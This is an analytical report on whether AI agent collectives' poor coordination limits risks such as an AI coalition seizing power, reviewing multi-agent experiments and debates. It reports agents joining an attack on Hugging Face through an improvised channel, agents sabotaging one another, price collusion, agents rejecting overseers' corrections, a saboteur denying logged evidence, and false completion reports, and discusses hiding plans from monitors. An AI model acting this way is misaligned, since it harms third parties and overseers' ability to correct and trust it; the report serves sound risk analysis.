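# Whether coordination failures among AI agents limit the danger from AI collectives

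## What an AI collective is and what it means for one to coordinate

AI agents are language models that use tools such as a computer, code or messages to pursue a goal over many steps. When a group of agents works without assigned roles, its members often duplicate work, stall, or undo what another has just done. The question is whether these coordination failures limit the harm that large groups of agents could cause.

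The answer affects which risks deserve attention now. Some bad outcomes need only one capable agent with the wrong goal or the wrong user. Others need hundreds or thousands of agents to act together for days. If current agents can't do that, those outcomes are further off than the skill of any single agent would suggest. If they can, or if the harm never required it, then testing one model at a time misses a large part of the danger. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, pointed out that developers test their systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon be interacting.

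### Agents, copies and channels

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the software that turns a model into an agent. The model plans a step, the software carries it out (for example, by running a command or editing a file), and the result goes back to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the task is complete. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a human produced it. The same caution applies to words like "agree", "promise" and "collude".

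A trained model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies at once as their computers allow. Training is the expensive part, and Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread its cost over millions of running instances. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the computers used to train the powerful AI he expects could afterwards run millions of instances of it, given the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

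Copies of one model have the same skills and habits, but each has its own context, meaning the text it has received so far, including its instructions, the results of its actions, and any messages. Copies still need to communicate, because one doesn't automatically know what another has just found out.

Agents communicate through ordinary software, by sending messages, posting on a forum, or reading and writing the same files. Coding agents mostly work through a code repository, a shared store of a program's files, where each contributor edits a separate copy and then asks to merge the changes into the common version. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each agent had its own simulated computer, and all of them shared a forum and a repository. Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody set up for them on purpose.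 In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another organized on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

An AI collective is many agents whose actions together produce an outcome, whether or not they communicate or share a goal. This broad definition covers groups that work in very different ways.

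### Three arrangements

In orchestration, one party (a human, a program or another agent) splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Suppose a shop owner asks a coding assistant for a new checkout page. The assistant starts one worker agent on the payment form, another on the database and a third on the tests, then puts the pieces together. The workers don't need to talk to one another. Commercial coding tools already work like this, although Reid and colleagues found, in talks with companies in mid-2026, that few organizations otherwise connect their agents by design. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the workers generally can't see the whole task, so a bad split by the orchestrator damages all the work that follows.

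In self-organization, agents divide the work and settle disputes among themselves. For example, Anthropic instructed groups of up to 80 agents to write a computer game together, with a forum to talk on and no manager. Each run lasted twelve hours.

The third arrangement is hardly a group, because the agents have different owners and no joint task and only act at the same time in a shared environment. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One assistant doing this is a nuisance, but if thousands do it on the same Friday, without communicating with each other, every restaurant looks full while many tables stay empty.

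Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this sort of pile-up because they tend to do the same thing in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the game project, 18 of them created a working branch of the code with the same name. In another trial, agents shared a computing system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. This is called correlated behaviour, which means that many agents do the same thing because they share a model, a prompt or a situation, without having agreed to.

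Real systems mix these arrangements. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared eight ways of running a group over 25,000 tasks, with between 4 and 256 agents. The best was a hybrid in which the experimenter fixed the order of turns and each agent chose its own role. It beat central coordination by 14% and full autonomy by 44%. Some groups also formed hierarchies that no one had designed, so an orchestrator can come from inside a self-organizing group as well as from outside. A claim that agents organize themselves badly is therefore incomplete without an account of how much structure they started with.

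### What coordination consists of

Coordination involves several tasks, and a group can do well at one while failing at another. The most useful evidence on these separate tasks comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 652 programming problems for pairs of agents. Each agent adds one feature to its own copy of the same program. It can message its partner at any time but can't see the partner's edits. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test whether both features work, having checked beforehand that a joint solution exists. Pairs running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of late 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

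These pairs were best at dividing the work. Messaging significantly reduced clashing edits for most of the models, and pairs that made a plan in the first turn had a clash rate of 29.4%, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. But messaging didn't measurably raise the success rate. An agent can know where its partner is working without knowing what the partner is building. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but still failed, because neither agent raised the question of what values their two pieces of code should use.

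To share knowledge, a member has to tell the others what it knows, and the others have to use it. Many pairs failed at the second step. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% of the failures to an agent that had received a clear account of its partner's work but carried on as though that work didn't exist. Anthropic tested both steps with a puzzle borrowed from research on human committees. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members held favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts scored near 100%.

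A group may also need to agree on one decision, which can be hard even when no member cares which decision it is. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents proposed numbers and exchanged messages, trying to settle on a common number, with no reason to prefer one over another. Groups of sixteen agreed more slowly and less often than groups of four, and a single disruptive member was enough to make agreement collapse. The effect of group size is more interesting than the failure rates, which are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform because the models tested were small (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B).

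About a third of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined came from agents that didn't keep their commitments. In one case, an agent said it would insert a check at particular lines of the code and later reported the job complete, but the check was not in the program. Its partner couldn't see that copy of the code and had relied on the claim.

Some of these failures may reflect missing abilities, but others look more like failures to use abilities the models already have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can formally predict a partner's move and then don't act on the prediction. Anthropic similarly concluded that its own models lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Safety researchers distinguish capability, what a model is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. In the successful *CooperBench* runs, agents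 divided roles, partitioned files and negotiated without being prompted to, though only rarely. Khatua and colleagues take this as a sign that the capability exists but is unreliable. If they are right, the weakness could shrink quickly, because a change in training or instructions can shift a propensity without making the model smarter.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

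Miscoordination (or coordination failure) occurs when agents share a goal but do worse than they could because their actions don't fit together. In a small experiment included in the survey, researchers trained one model on American rules of the road, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it.

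Conflict arises when agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome where the agents could have reached another that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all fit this definition. In one example, Anthropic gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabling each other's accounts and writing scripts to find and kill rival processes.

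Miscoordination and conflict can look the same from outside because the group does badly in both. *CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled group experiments, has an example of each. In a manufacturing and trading game, a team of ten agents never formed a common plan, and one member gave up on trading and made everything it urgently needed itself. In an investment game, the agents communicated well, reached a shared understanding of the situation, and used it to settle on keeping their money instead of investing it in the group. Better communication might have helped the manufacturing team, but it would not have helped the investors.

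Collusion is cooperation that the agents' operators, or society, do not want. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market, each aiming to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Much simpler software may have done something similar in real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Their definition of collusion also covers agents that are not rivals but share a goal that is itself the problem, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

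The coordination-limit argument holds that because AI agents organize themselves poorly, the dangers that require many AIs to act together are limited. Its evidence comes from cases of miscoordination. This evidence is not relevant to conflict, since the agents in the programming feud did their damage without any joint plan. It is somewhat relevant to collusion, because the members of a large conspiracy would need to divide work and keep promises, as in any other project. It is less relevant when the collusion requires little coordination, such as matching a rival's listed price.

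Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse because these stem from the agents' goals. The evidence on conflict is mixed so far. In the programming feud, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Anthropic observed that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

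### The four positions

- According to the coordination-limit argument, agents organize themselves so poorly that the dangers requiring many AIs to act together are bounded for now.
- According to the orchestrator reply, a human, a program or one capable agent can split the task and assign the parts, so the group never needs to organize itself.
- According to the capability reply, poor coordination is a weakness of particular generations of models, and more capable ones will coordinate better.
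- According to the reply from uncoordinated harm, groups of agents can do serious damage through conflict or correlated behaviour without coordinating at all.

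## The argument that poor self-organization limits the danger

Researchers who measure how badly AI agents cooperate mostly draw conclusions about how useful the agents are. Writers who doubt that AIs would unite against people mostly argue from history and game theory. The coordination-limit argument combines the two, but no author appears to have stated it in full, so what follows is a reconstruction:

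1. Some grave harms require many AI agents to act jointly.
2. To act jointly, agents have to divide the work, share what they know and agree on what to do.
3. Current agents fail at these tasks unless someone imposes a structure on them, such as assigned roles or a manager.
4. So those harms are out of reach for now.

A coalition of AIs seizing control of a country would be a harm of this kind. A break-in at a single company probably wouldn't be, because one capable agent might carry it out alone.

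The reasoning has two gaps. First, premise 3 is about groups without an imposed structure, so the conclusion holds only if nobody imposes one. Second, a group that often fails can still succeed if it can keep trying. A group that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once if it gets ten independent attempts.

The strongest support for the argument is that agents planning something forbidden would have to work in secret. Researchers test agents under easier conditions, where the goal is permitted, the partners are known, the channel works and nobody interferes. Agents working in secret would have to find willing partners, keep their messages and notes away from human readers, and rely on every member not to give the plan away. If agents fail under the easier conditions, they should do worse under these. They also might not get many attempts, because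 a failed software project is easy to retry, whereas a failed conspiracy may alert the people who can shut it down.

### Doubts that AIs would unite

The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* comes closest to advocating this argument. It reviews the usual reasons for expecting AIs to cooperate easily and finds them weak. AIs might merge their goals into one, but this is hard if an AI has no explicit statement of its goals. They might read one another's source code, but the post compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but humans are also similar to one another and don't cooperate reliably.

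One commenter replied with a thought experiment in which billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann run on servers around the world and decide that they had better be in charge. The questioner doubted that the copies would collectively decide anything, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial, and expected most of them to end up working for some group of humans. But the questioner also granted that humans could lose power to AIs that coordinate poorly, and so roughly accepted premise 3 without accepting the conclusion.

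The natural analogy is a human revolt, which economists describe as a collective-action problem. Everyone under a hated ruler would gain from a successful revolt whether or not they took part, but those who take part risk prison or death if too few others join, so people wait for one another. Even people who accept the risk need to know who else will act, and when, which is why rulers ban meetings and plant informers.

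In a forum thread, *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, the economist Robin Hanson and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued over whether AIs would face similar obstacles. By Kokotajlo's account, Hanson held that people already live with the possibility of coups and need a special reason to worry more about coups by AIs. Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but he was sceptical that they would "naturally form a coalition" against people, since each AI starts out serving particular humans.

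Kokotajlo answered that European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world between them. He expects rival AIs to make similar deals that exclude humans. Human conspirators have also carried out successful coups, so he thinks AIs that coordinate only as well as humans would probably attempt one once they were likely to win.

This is a good answer to Hanson, but it depends on AIs coordinating at least as well as people. The coordination-limit argument is that current agents coordinate worse than people, which experiments can test.

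The analogy with revolts is also imperfect. The main obstacle to a human revolt is that people who want the same outcome would each rather let someone else take the risk. In the experiments, AI agents share a goal and have nothing to lose, but they still get the practical work of coordinating wrong. An AI conspiracy might face both obstacles, or only the practical one if its members were copies with the same aim and no fear of punishment.

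### Collusion that designers can prevent

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding, a claim that is easy to confuse with the coordination-limit argument. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) responds to the belief that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, which would make it pointless to have them check one another. In his scheme, some AI systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and people choose among the plans. A deceptive proposal then fails if even one critic exposes it.

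He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder:

| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| The scheme works even if some refuse | The scheme fails unless all take part |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others mostly can't observe |
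| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Actors lack shared knowledge of their situation |

The number of agents a scheme involves matters much less if it can succeed without some of them. Suppose that a scheme needs all of its *n* members, and that each does its part with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 agents and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 agents. If the scheme needs only 600 of the 1,000, enough agents will almost always join, even if each joins with a probability of just 0.7. Copies of one model also aren't independent, since whatever leads one copy to join will probably lead others to join. About 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack evidently didn't need the rest.

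Drexler means his claim to hold for AI systems far more capable than people, as long as designers keep them different, give them opposing jobs and restrict how they communicate. The coordination-limit argument doesn't require such a design, but unlike Drexler's claim, it relies on agents being bad at cooperating. Better models could therefore remove the coordination limit and leave Drexler's protection in place. But an operator who runs a thousand copies of one model on a shared message board has given up most of Drexler's protection, even if the copies cooperate badly.

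### Two coding agents against one

*CooperBench* is probably the best evidence for premise 3. It found that pairs of coding agents succeeded about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The tasks were realistic, since eight of the researchers, all with experience as software engineers, wrote the features for twelve widely used open-source programs. The pairs couldn't ignore each other, because the researchers' separate solutions clashed in 77.3% of the tasks.

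Khatua and colleagues split the work in advance by giving each agent its own feature, although the pair was free to redivide it. A group organizing itself from nothing would also have to divide the work, so the experiment doesn't fully test self-organization. Adding that step would probably have made the results worse.

All five models in the study did worse in pairs than alone. The gap was smaller for two Qwen models, mostly because they also did badly alone. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination, while harder ones force them to handle coding and coordination at the same time.

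In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline may have occurred simply because each extra agent is another chance for something to go wrong. If every agent independently did its part with the same probability, a success rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the agents probably also interfered with one another. The coordination-limit argument depends on such a trend, but a trial with at most four agents can't establish what happens with hundreds. Anthropic's swarms of up to 80 agents also did badly, all building poor games, but that experiment didn't compare them with a single agent.

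The agents failed even though they spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Many of the messages were repetitive or false, and some questions got no answer. In one run, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no reply, and both continued with assumptions that might not match. Khatua and colleagues attributed 26% of the failures they read by hand to communication breakdowns of this sort.

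More of the failures came from agents that ignored what their partners had told them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives an example in its account of the study, *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). One agent warned its partner that adding a certain section header together with the first agent's code would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code, and did so.

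Khatua and colleagues suggest that an agent may ignore a clear message because of how developers train models. A model that talks to the public learns to be wary of claims it can't check, because some users try to mislead it. An agent in *CooperBench* can't check its partner's claims either, so it may rely on the version of the program it can see, which doesn't contain the partner's changes.

This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, part of the failure comes from the separate copies, and agents that could inspect each other's work might do considerably better. Khatua and colleagues recommend promises that a partner can check, such as pasting in the exact code that will connect the two halves. Better instructions made little difference in their tests, and Stanford HAI reports that the researchers expect training to solve the problem.

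The result has other limitations. By December 2026, developers had replaced the best models in the experiment more than once. All the tasks involved programming. Khatua and colleagues also contrast their pairs of models with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they didn't test any human teams in the experiment.

### Groups that cannot talk

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compares AI groups with human groups in a guessing game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's guesses. After each round they all receive the same feedback, which in some games is only a direction ("too high") and in others the exact error ("too high by 25"). A game lasts at most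 15 rounds. The human results came from an experiment published in 2011, and the researchers matched the AI groups' sizes and targets to it.

Knowing the exact error should help a group a lot, and it did help people. Human groups of two or three players needed 4.3 rounds on average when they knew the exact error, and 9.3 when they knew only its direction. AI groups of the same size, each running on a single model, needed between 5.0 and 11.3 rounds with the exact error, depending on the model and the prompt. Some did worse with the exact error than with only the direction. In groups of ten or more, people took 11.1 rounds and the AI groups took between 11.6 and the maximum of 15.

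A group can overshoot when each player tries to correct the whole error. If three players are 30 short of the target and each adds 30, the total ends up 60 too high. Then they all cut back at once. On average, the human groups corrected about 77% of the error in each round, which brought them closer without overshooting. The AI groups corrected about 139%, so they tended to swing from one side of the target to the other.

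People also found a better solution. In the larger human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for an entire game with exact feedback, which left fewer people to make the adjustments. None of the AI players did this, and they kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target. In small groups, telling the models to develop consistent roles didn't reliably help. Mixing different models in a group didn't help either. Human groups also got faster over successive games, while most AI groups stayed about the same.

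So these models couldn't develop complementary roles without talking, which supports premise 3. But the overall results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When players knew only the direction, small AI groups beat the human average with every model. With exact feedback, two DeepSeek models prompted to reason step by step also did slightly better than people in groups of four to seven. The AI deficit is clearest in large groups, but that comparison includes only four human groups. The models are also old: Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.

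### The AI Village

The experiments above last minutes or hours and have a right answer. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents open-ended goals and leaves them running for weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months, from April to December 2025. In that time the project ran 19 models on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a memory that carried over from day to day, and all shared a group chat. The Village started with four agents and had eleven by the end of the year.

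The project's best-known failure began when OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people while the agents were organizing an event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and each lost more than eight hours to it. Similarly, when Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and reported that its computer was broken, other agents began to doubt their own computers. The project removed o3 after months of such incidents.

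Tekofsky also remarks briefly that single agents working on a Village goal were typically "similarly effective to the whole village", which is stronger evidence for the coordination-limit argument. If that holds generally, a group of this kind is about as capable, and so about as dangerous, as one of its members. But the remark is based on only a few trials, and Tekofsky doesn't give figures for them. The group also helped in at least one case, a contest to win as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the copiers scored more than they would have alone.

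For her article *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* in the magazine *Asterisk*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer after it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. She found that much of the trouble came from memory. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so after every 40 actions it chooses what to add to a memory file, and when the file gets too long, it summarizes it. The summary keeps the conclusions but tends to leave out the doubts, so a later session may start from a note that a problem has been solved when nobody had really checked. The agents wrote handoff notes and guides to make up for this, but they rarely went back to read them.

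The agents also let projects grow until nothing came of them. When they got a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, one proposed a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones, with each agent praising the previous one's addition. Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents were supposed to write a constitution and then use it to make policy. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. Even in a recent Village fundraiser, the agents put more work into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors.

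These groups were bad at getting things done, but if anything they agreed too easily. In one case, the agents spent a day looking for a document that they had hallucinated. When humans told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting, and an agent later recorded that the Village had chosen to trust its collective experience over the authorities. The agents stayed united despite their poor judgement. A group that can adopt a false belief together, and hold on to it against its overseers, might adopt a harmful plan in the same way. The Village therefore gives premise 2 less support on agreement than on its other two requirements.

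The rest of the evidence may not generalize far, as Tekofsky acknowledges. The Village ran only one instance of each model, with one accumulated memory, so when Gemini 2.5 Pro kept expecting its computer to fail, that might have been a trait of the model or a result of its earlier notes about errors. The agents also had to work by clicking around a screen, which models were bad at then. Later agents that year were more truthful and stayed on task longer. Kozobarich doubts that such improvements will be enough for groups, because many of the failures she saw arose from interactions between agents rather than within any one agent.

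Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. Such evidence is poorly suited to the coordination-limit argument, which depends on groups of agents being unable to do certain things. Even a long list of failures doesn't establish that inability. One clear success by a self-organized group would be much stronger evidence against the argument than the failures are for it.

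### Coordinating in secret

The Village agents played a game that comes closer to testing coordination under suspicion than anything else in these sources. While they built a role-playing game together, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day. Any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a recognizable reference to an egg into the code without getting caught.

Kozobarich reports that the agents were mostly terrible at sabotage. Some saboteurs announced themselves in the group chat, and others were so helpful that they could hardly play the part. The agents also acted on unfounded suspicions. DeepSeek's agent decided that the spacing in GPT-5's badly indented code spelled out a hidden egg message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Members of a real conspiracy would need to keep quiet and trust one another, and these agents failed to do either.

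On the other hand, one saboteur nearly escaped detection despite confessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine update that it had rolled a one. When Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied having revealed anything, and kept denying it after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Some of the others couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologized for spreading unverified information. So the agents were poor at catching deception as well as at carrying it out, which matters if developers use AI agents to monitor other AI agents.

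It is also unclear whether the saboteurs were unable to deceive or just reluctant. If training had made them reluctant, their clumsiness is reassuring about those models, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave if training or a malicious user had pushed it towards a harmful goal.

Long plans should be especially hard to hide if agents depend on written memory. A Village agent that wanted to continue a plot the next day would have to record it in its memory file, where the people running the project could read it. I find this the most convincing reason to think that secrecy makes coordination harder. But written memory protects people only if somebody reads the files and understands them.

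Inferring that agents would fail to coordinate secretly because they fail openly also assumes that the secret task is at least as complicated as the open one. The secret task was simpler in Anthropic's simulated market, where agents colluded on prices without a direct communication channel. Agents that can't write a program together may still be able to collude in this way.

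## The reply that an orchestrator supplies the missing organization

Most of the failures described so far happened in groups where no agent had authority over the others. In *CooperBench* and the AI Village, each agent therefore had to work out what the others were doing and how that affected its own task. The reply is that an orchestrator removes this problem, because the workers only have to follow its instructions and it can check their work.

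Anthropic similarly reports that its agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, exchanging well-defined requests and results, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Someone making this reply can therefore accept that self-organizing groups do badly (premise 3 of the coordination-limit argument) and still deny that the dangerous groups would have to organize themselves.

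### How an orchestrated run works

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe an unusually large example at Anthropic. They had 1,000 agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, but he wrote it for mathematicians and left out obvious steps that a Lean proof must include.

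One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Each step of the arrangement guards against a failure that groups of equals have shown:

1. The lead splits the goal into parts. Without a split, copies of one model tend to start in the same place, like the 18 agents out of 30 that created a branch with the same name.
2. Each part gets an exact specification, which would have helped the *CooperBench* pair that never discussed what values their code should use. In Lean, the precise statement of a theorem settles such questions, and an agent can build on a statement before anyone has proved it.
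3. The lead assigns the parts, and helpers claim them in a shared database. Everyone can see which tasks are taken, which reduces duplicated work.
4. Helpers work separately. Each has its own simulated computer and its own copy of the files, so it can't undo another helper's unfinished work.
5. A program checks the results before they count as finished, so nobody has to rely on a false report like the one that misled an agent in *CooperBench*. In the Fermat run, a proof that didn't work would fail the check whatever the helper said about it.
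6. Helpers record finished work and notes in the database. An agent that has lost track of the project can look up its current state instead of trusting its own summary, which was a common source of trouble in the Village.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered it during the run, but the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

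But the engineers had already done much of the splitting. They supplied 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results that agents had proved in an earlier project. So the run is good evidence that a lead and 999 helpers can carry out a plan whose main stages are known, but weaker evidence that a lead can find those stages. Martin and colleagues also don't report a run with the same 1,000 agents and no lead, so the database and the automatic checking might account for much of the success.

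### Large proofs by structured teams

The earlier project gives some reason to think so. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. In their first, failed attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, as the coordination-limit argument would lead us to expect. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

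Prove2Me kept a graph that linked each theorem to the smaller theorems needed to prove it. Any agent could split a theorem further, and agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. The platform also stored statements separately from their proofs and let agents use ordinary language to search for existing results. According to DAPLab (2026) at Columbia, this meant contributors could reuse a result instead of proving it again. The final proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems and ran to 13 million lines.

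Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, but nobody assigned the tasks one by one. A shared record of the remaining tasks supplied most of the missing organization. This makes the orchestrator reply stronger in one respect, because a group may not need a capable manager if someone gives it the right software.

The agents also listened to each other better than the pairs in *CooperBench* did. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, records that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agent checked the point, agreed and dropped its planned proof. A day later, an agent reviewed a lemma that another agent had expected to take days and found that its proof relied on a theorem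 the project had estimated would take months.

A likely reason is that listeners can easily check mathematicians' claims. The Fermat agents could examine a disputed argument for themselves, while the *CooperBench* agents couldn't see their partners' work.

The 1,000-agent team used roughly 2 billion output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), compared with roughly 6 billion for the September project, and its proof was a seventh as long. But the later team also had a newer model and could start from some of the earlier team's results, so the comparison doesn't establish that a lead works better than a graph.

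In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed a larger project, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the proof, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's version has 43.1 million lines.

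The agents began with a plan here too. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, show the initial blueprint that Axiom gave the agents, which divides the proof into 108 milestones. The plan followed the published literature, but a published argument for one major component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, didn't hold up, so the team had to take another route. The checker wouldn't accept the faulty step, whereas in many projects an error in the plan would spread unnoticed through the work of everyone who relied on it.

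All three proofs contradict any general claim that large numbers of current agents can't work together, but they are consistent with premise 3 because people had prepared a structure for each group.

### Which tasks gain from an orchestrator

Successful projects can't show how much an orchestrator adds, because they have no comparison group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models up to the level of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had at most four agents and the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had fewer turns.

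The table gives the single agent's average score on five of the task sets and how much higher or lower each kind of team scored. In the last column, the agents had no contact with one another, and a program simply joined their answers.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrated team | Equals who talk | Agents without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
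| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth set of tasks, which involved administering computer systems by typing commands, orchestrated teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

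Financial analysis gained the most because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read a company's filings while another looks at regulation and a third at the company's operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting in the game Minecraft lost the most because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages.

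Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordinating remains.

These results count against the orchestrator reply. Orchestrated teams beat teams of equals on only two of the five task sets, and by small margins. If the lack of a manager were the main problem, they should have won clearly. Performance depended far more on whether the task could be divided than on who divided it. Orchestration did seem to contain mistakes better. In an estimate from the agents' logs, errors compounded 4.4 times as much in orchestrated teams as in a single agent, compared with 7.8 times among equals and 17.2 times among agents without contact. But this measure didn't significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other factors.

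Results from small teams may also understate the value of an orchestrator. In a team of four agents without a lead, only six pairs might need to communicate, but in a team of 1,000 there are 499,500 such pairs. If one of the 1,000 agents is the lead, each of the other 999 needs to communicate only with it.

The coding company Cursor had trouble with a much smaller group of agents of equal rank. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of its experience, 20 agents coordinating through shared files achieved only as much as two or three would have. Agents had to lock a file before changing it to avoid clashes, but they waited for locks, forgot to release them or failed while holding them. A more forgiving system fixed some of this, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, since none was responsible for the whole project.

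Cursor then separated planners from workers. Planners study the program and create tasks, and they can start further planners for particular parts of it. Workers carry out the tasks. Before this change, the agents had no assigned jobs, and none of them took on the hard parts of a long project. That failure is easy to miss in short experiments like *CooperBench*, which gave each agent a definite job.

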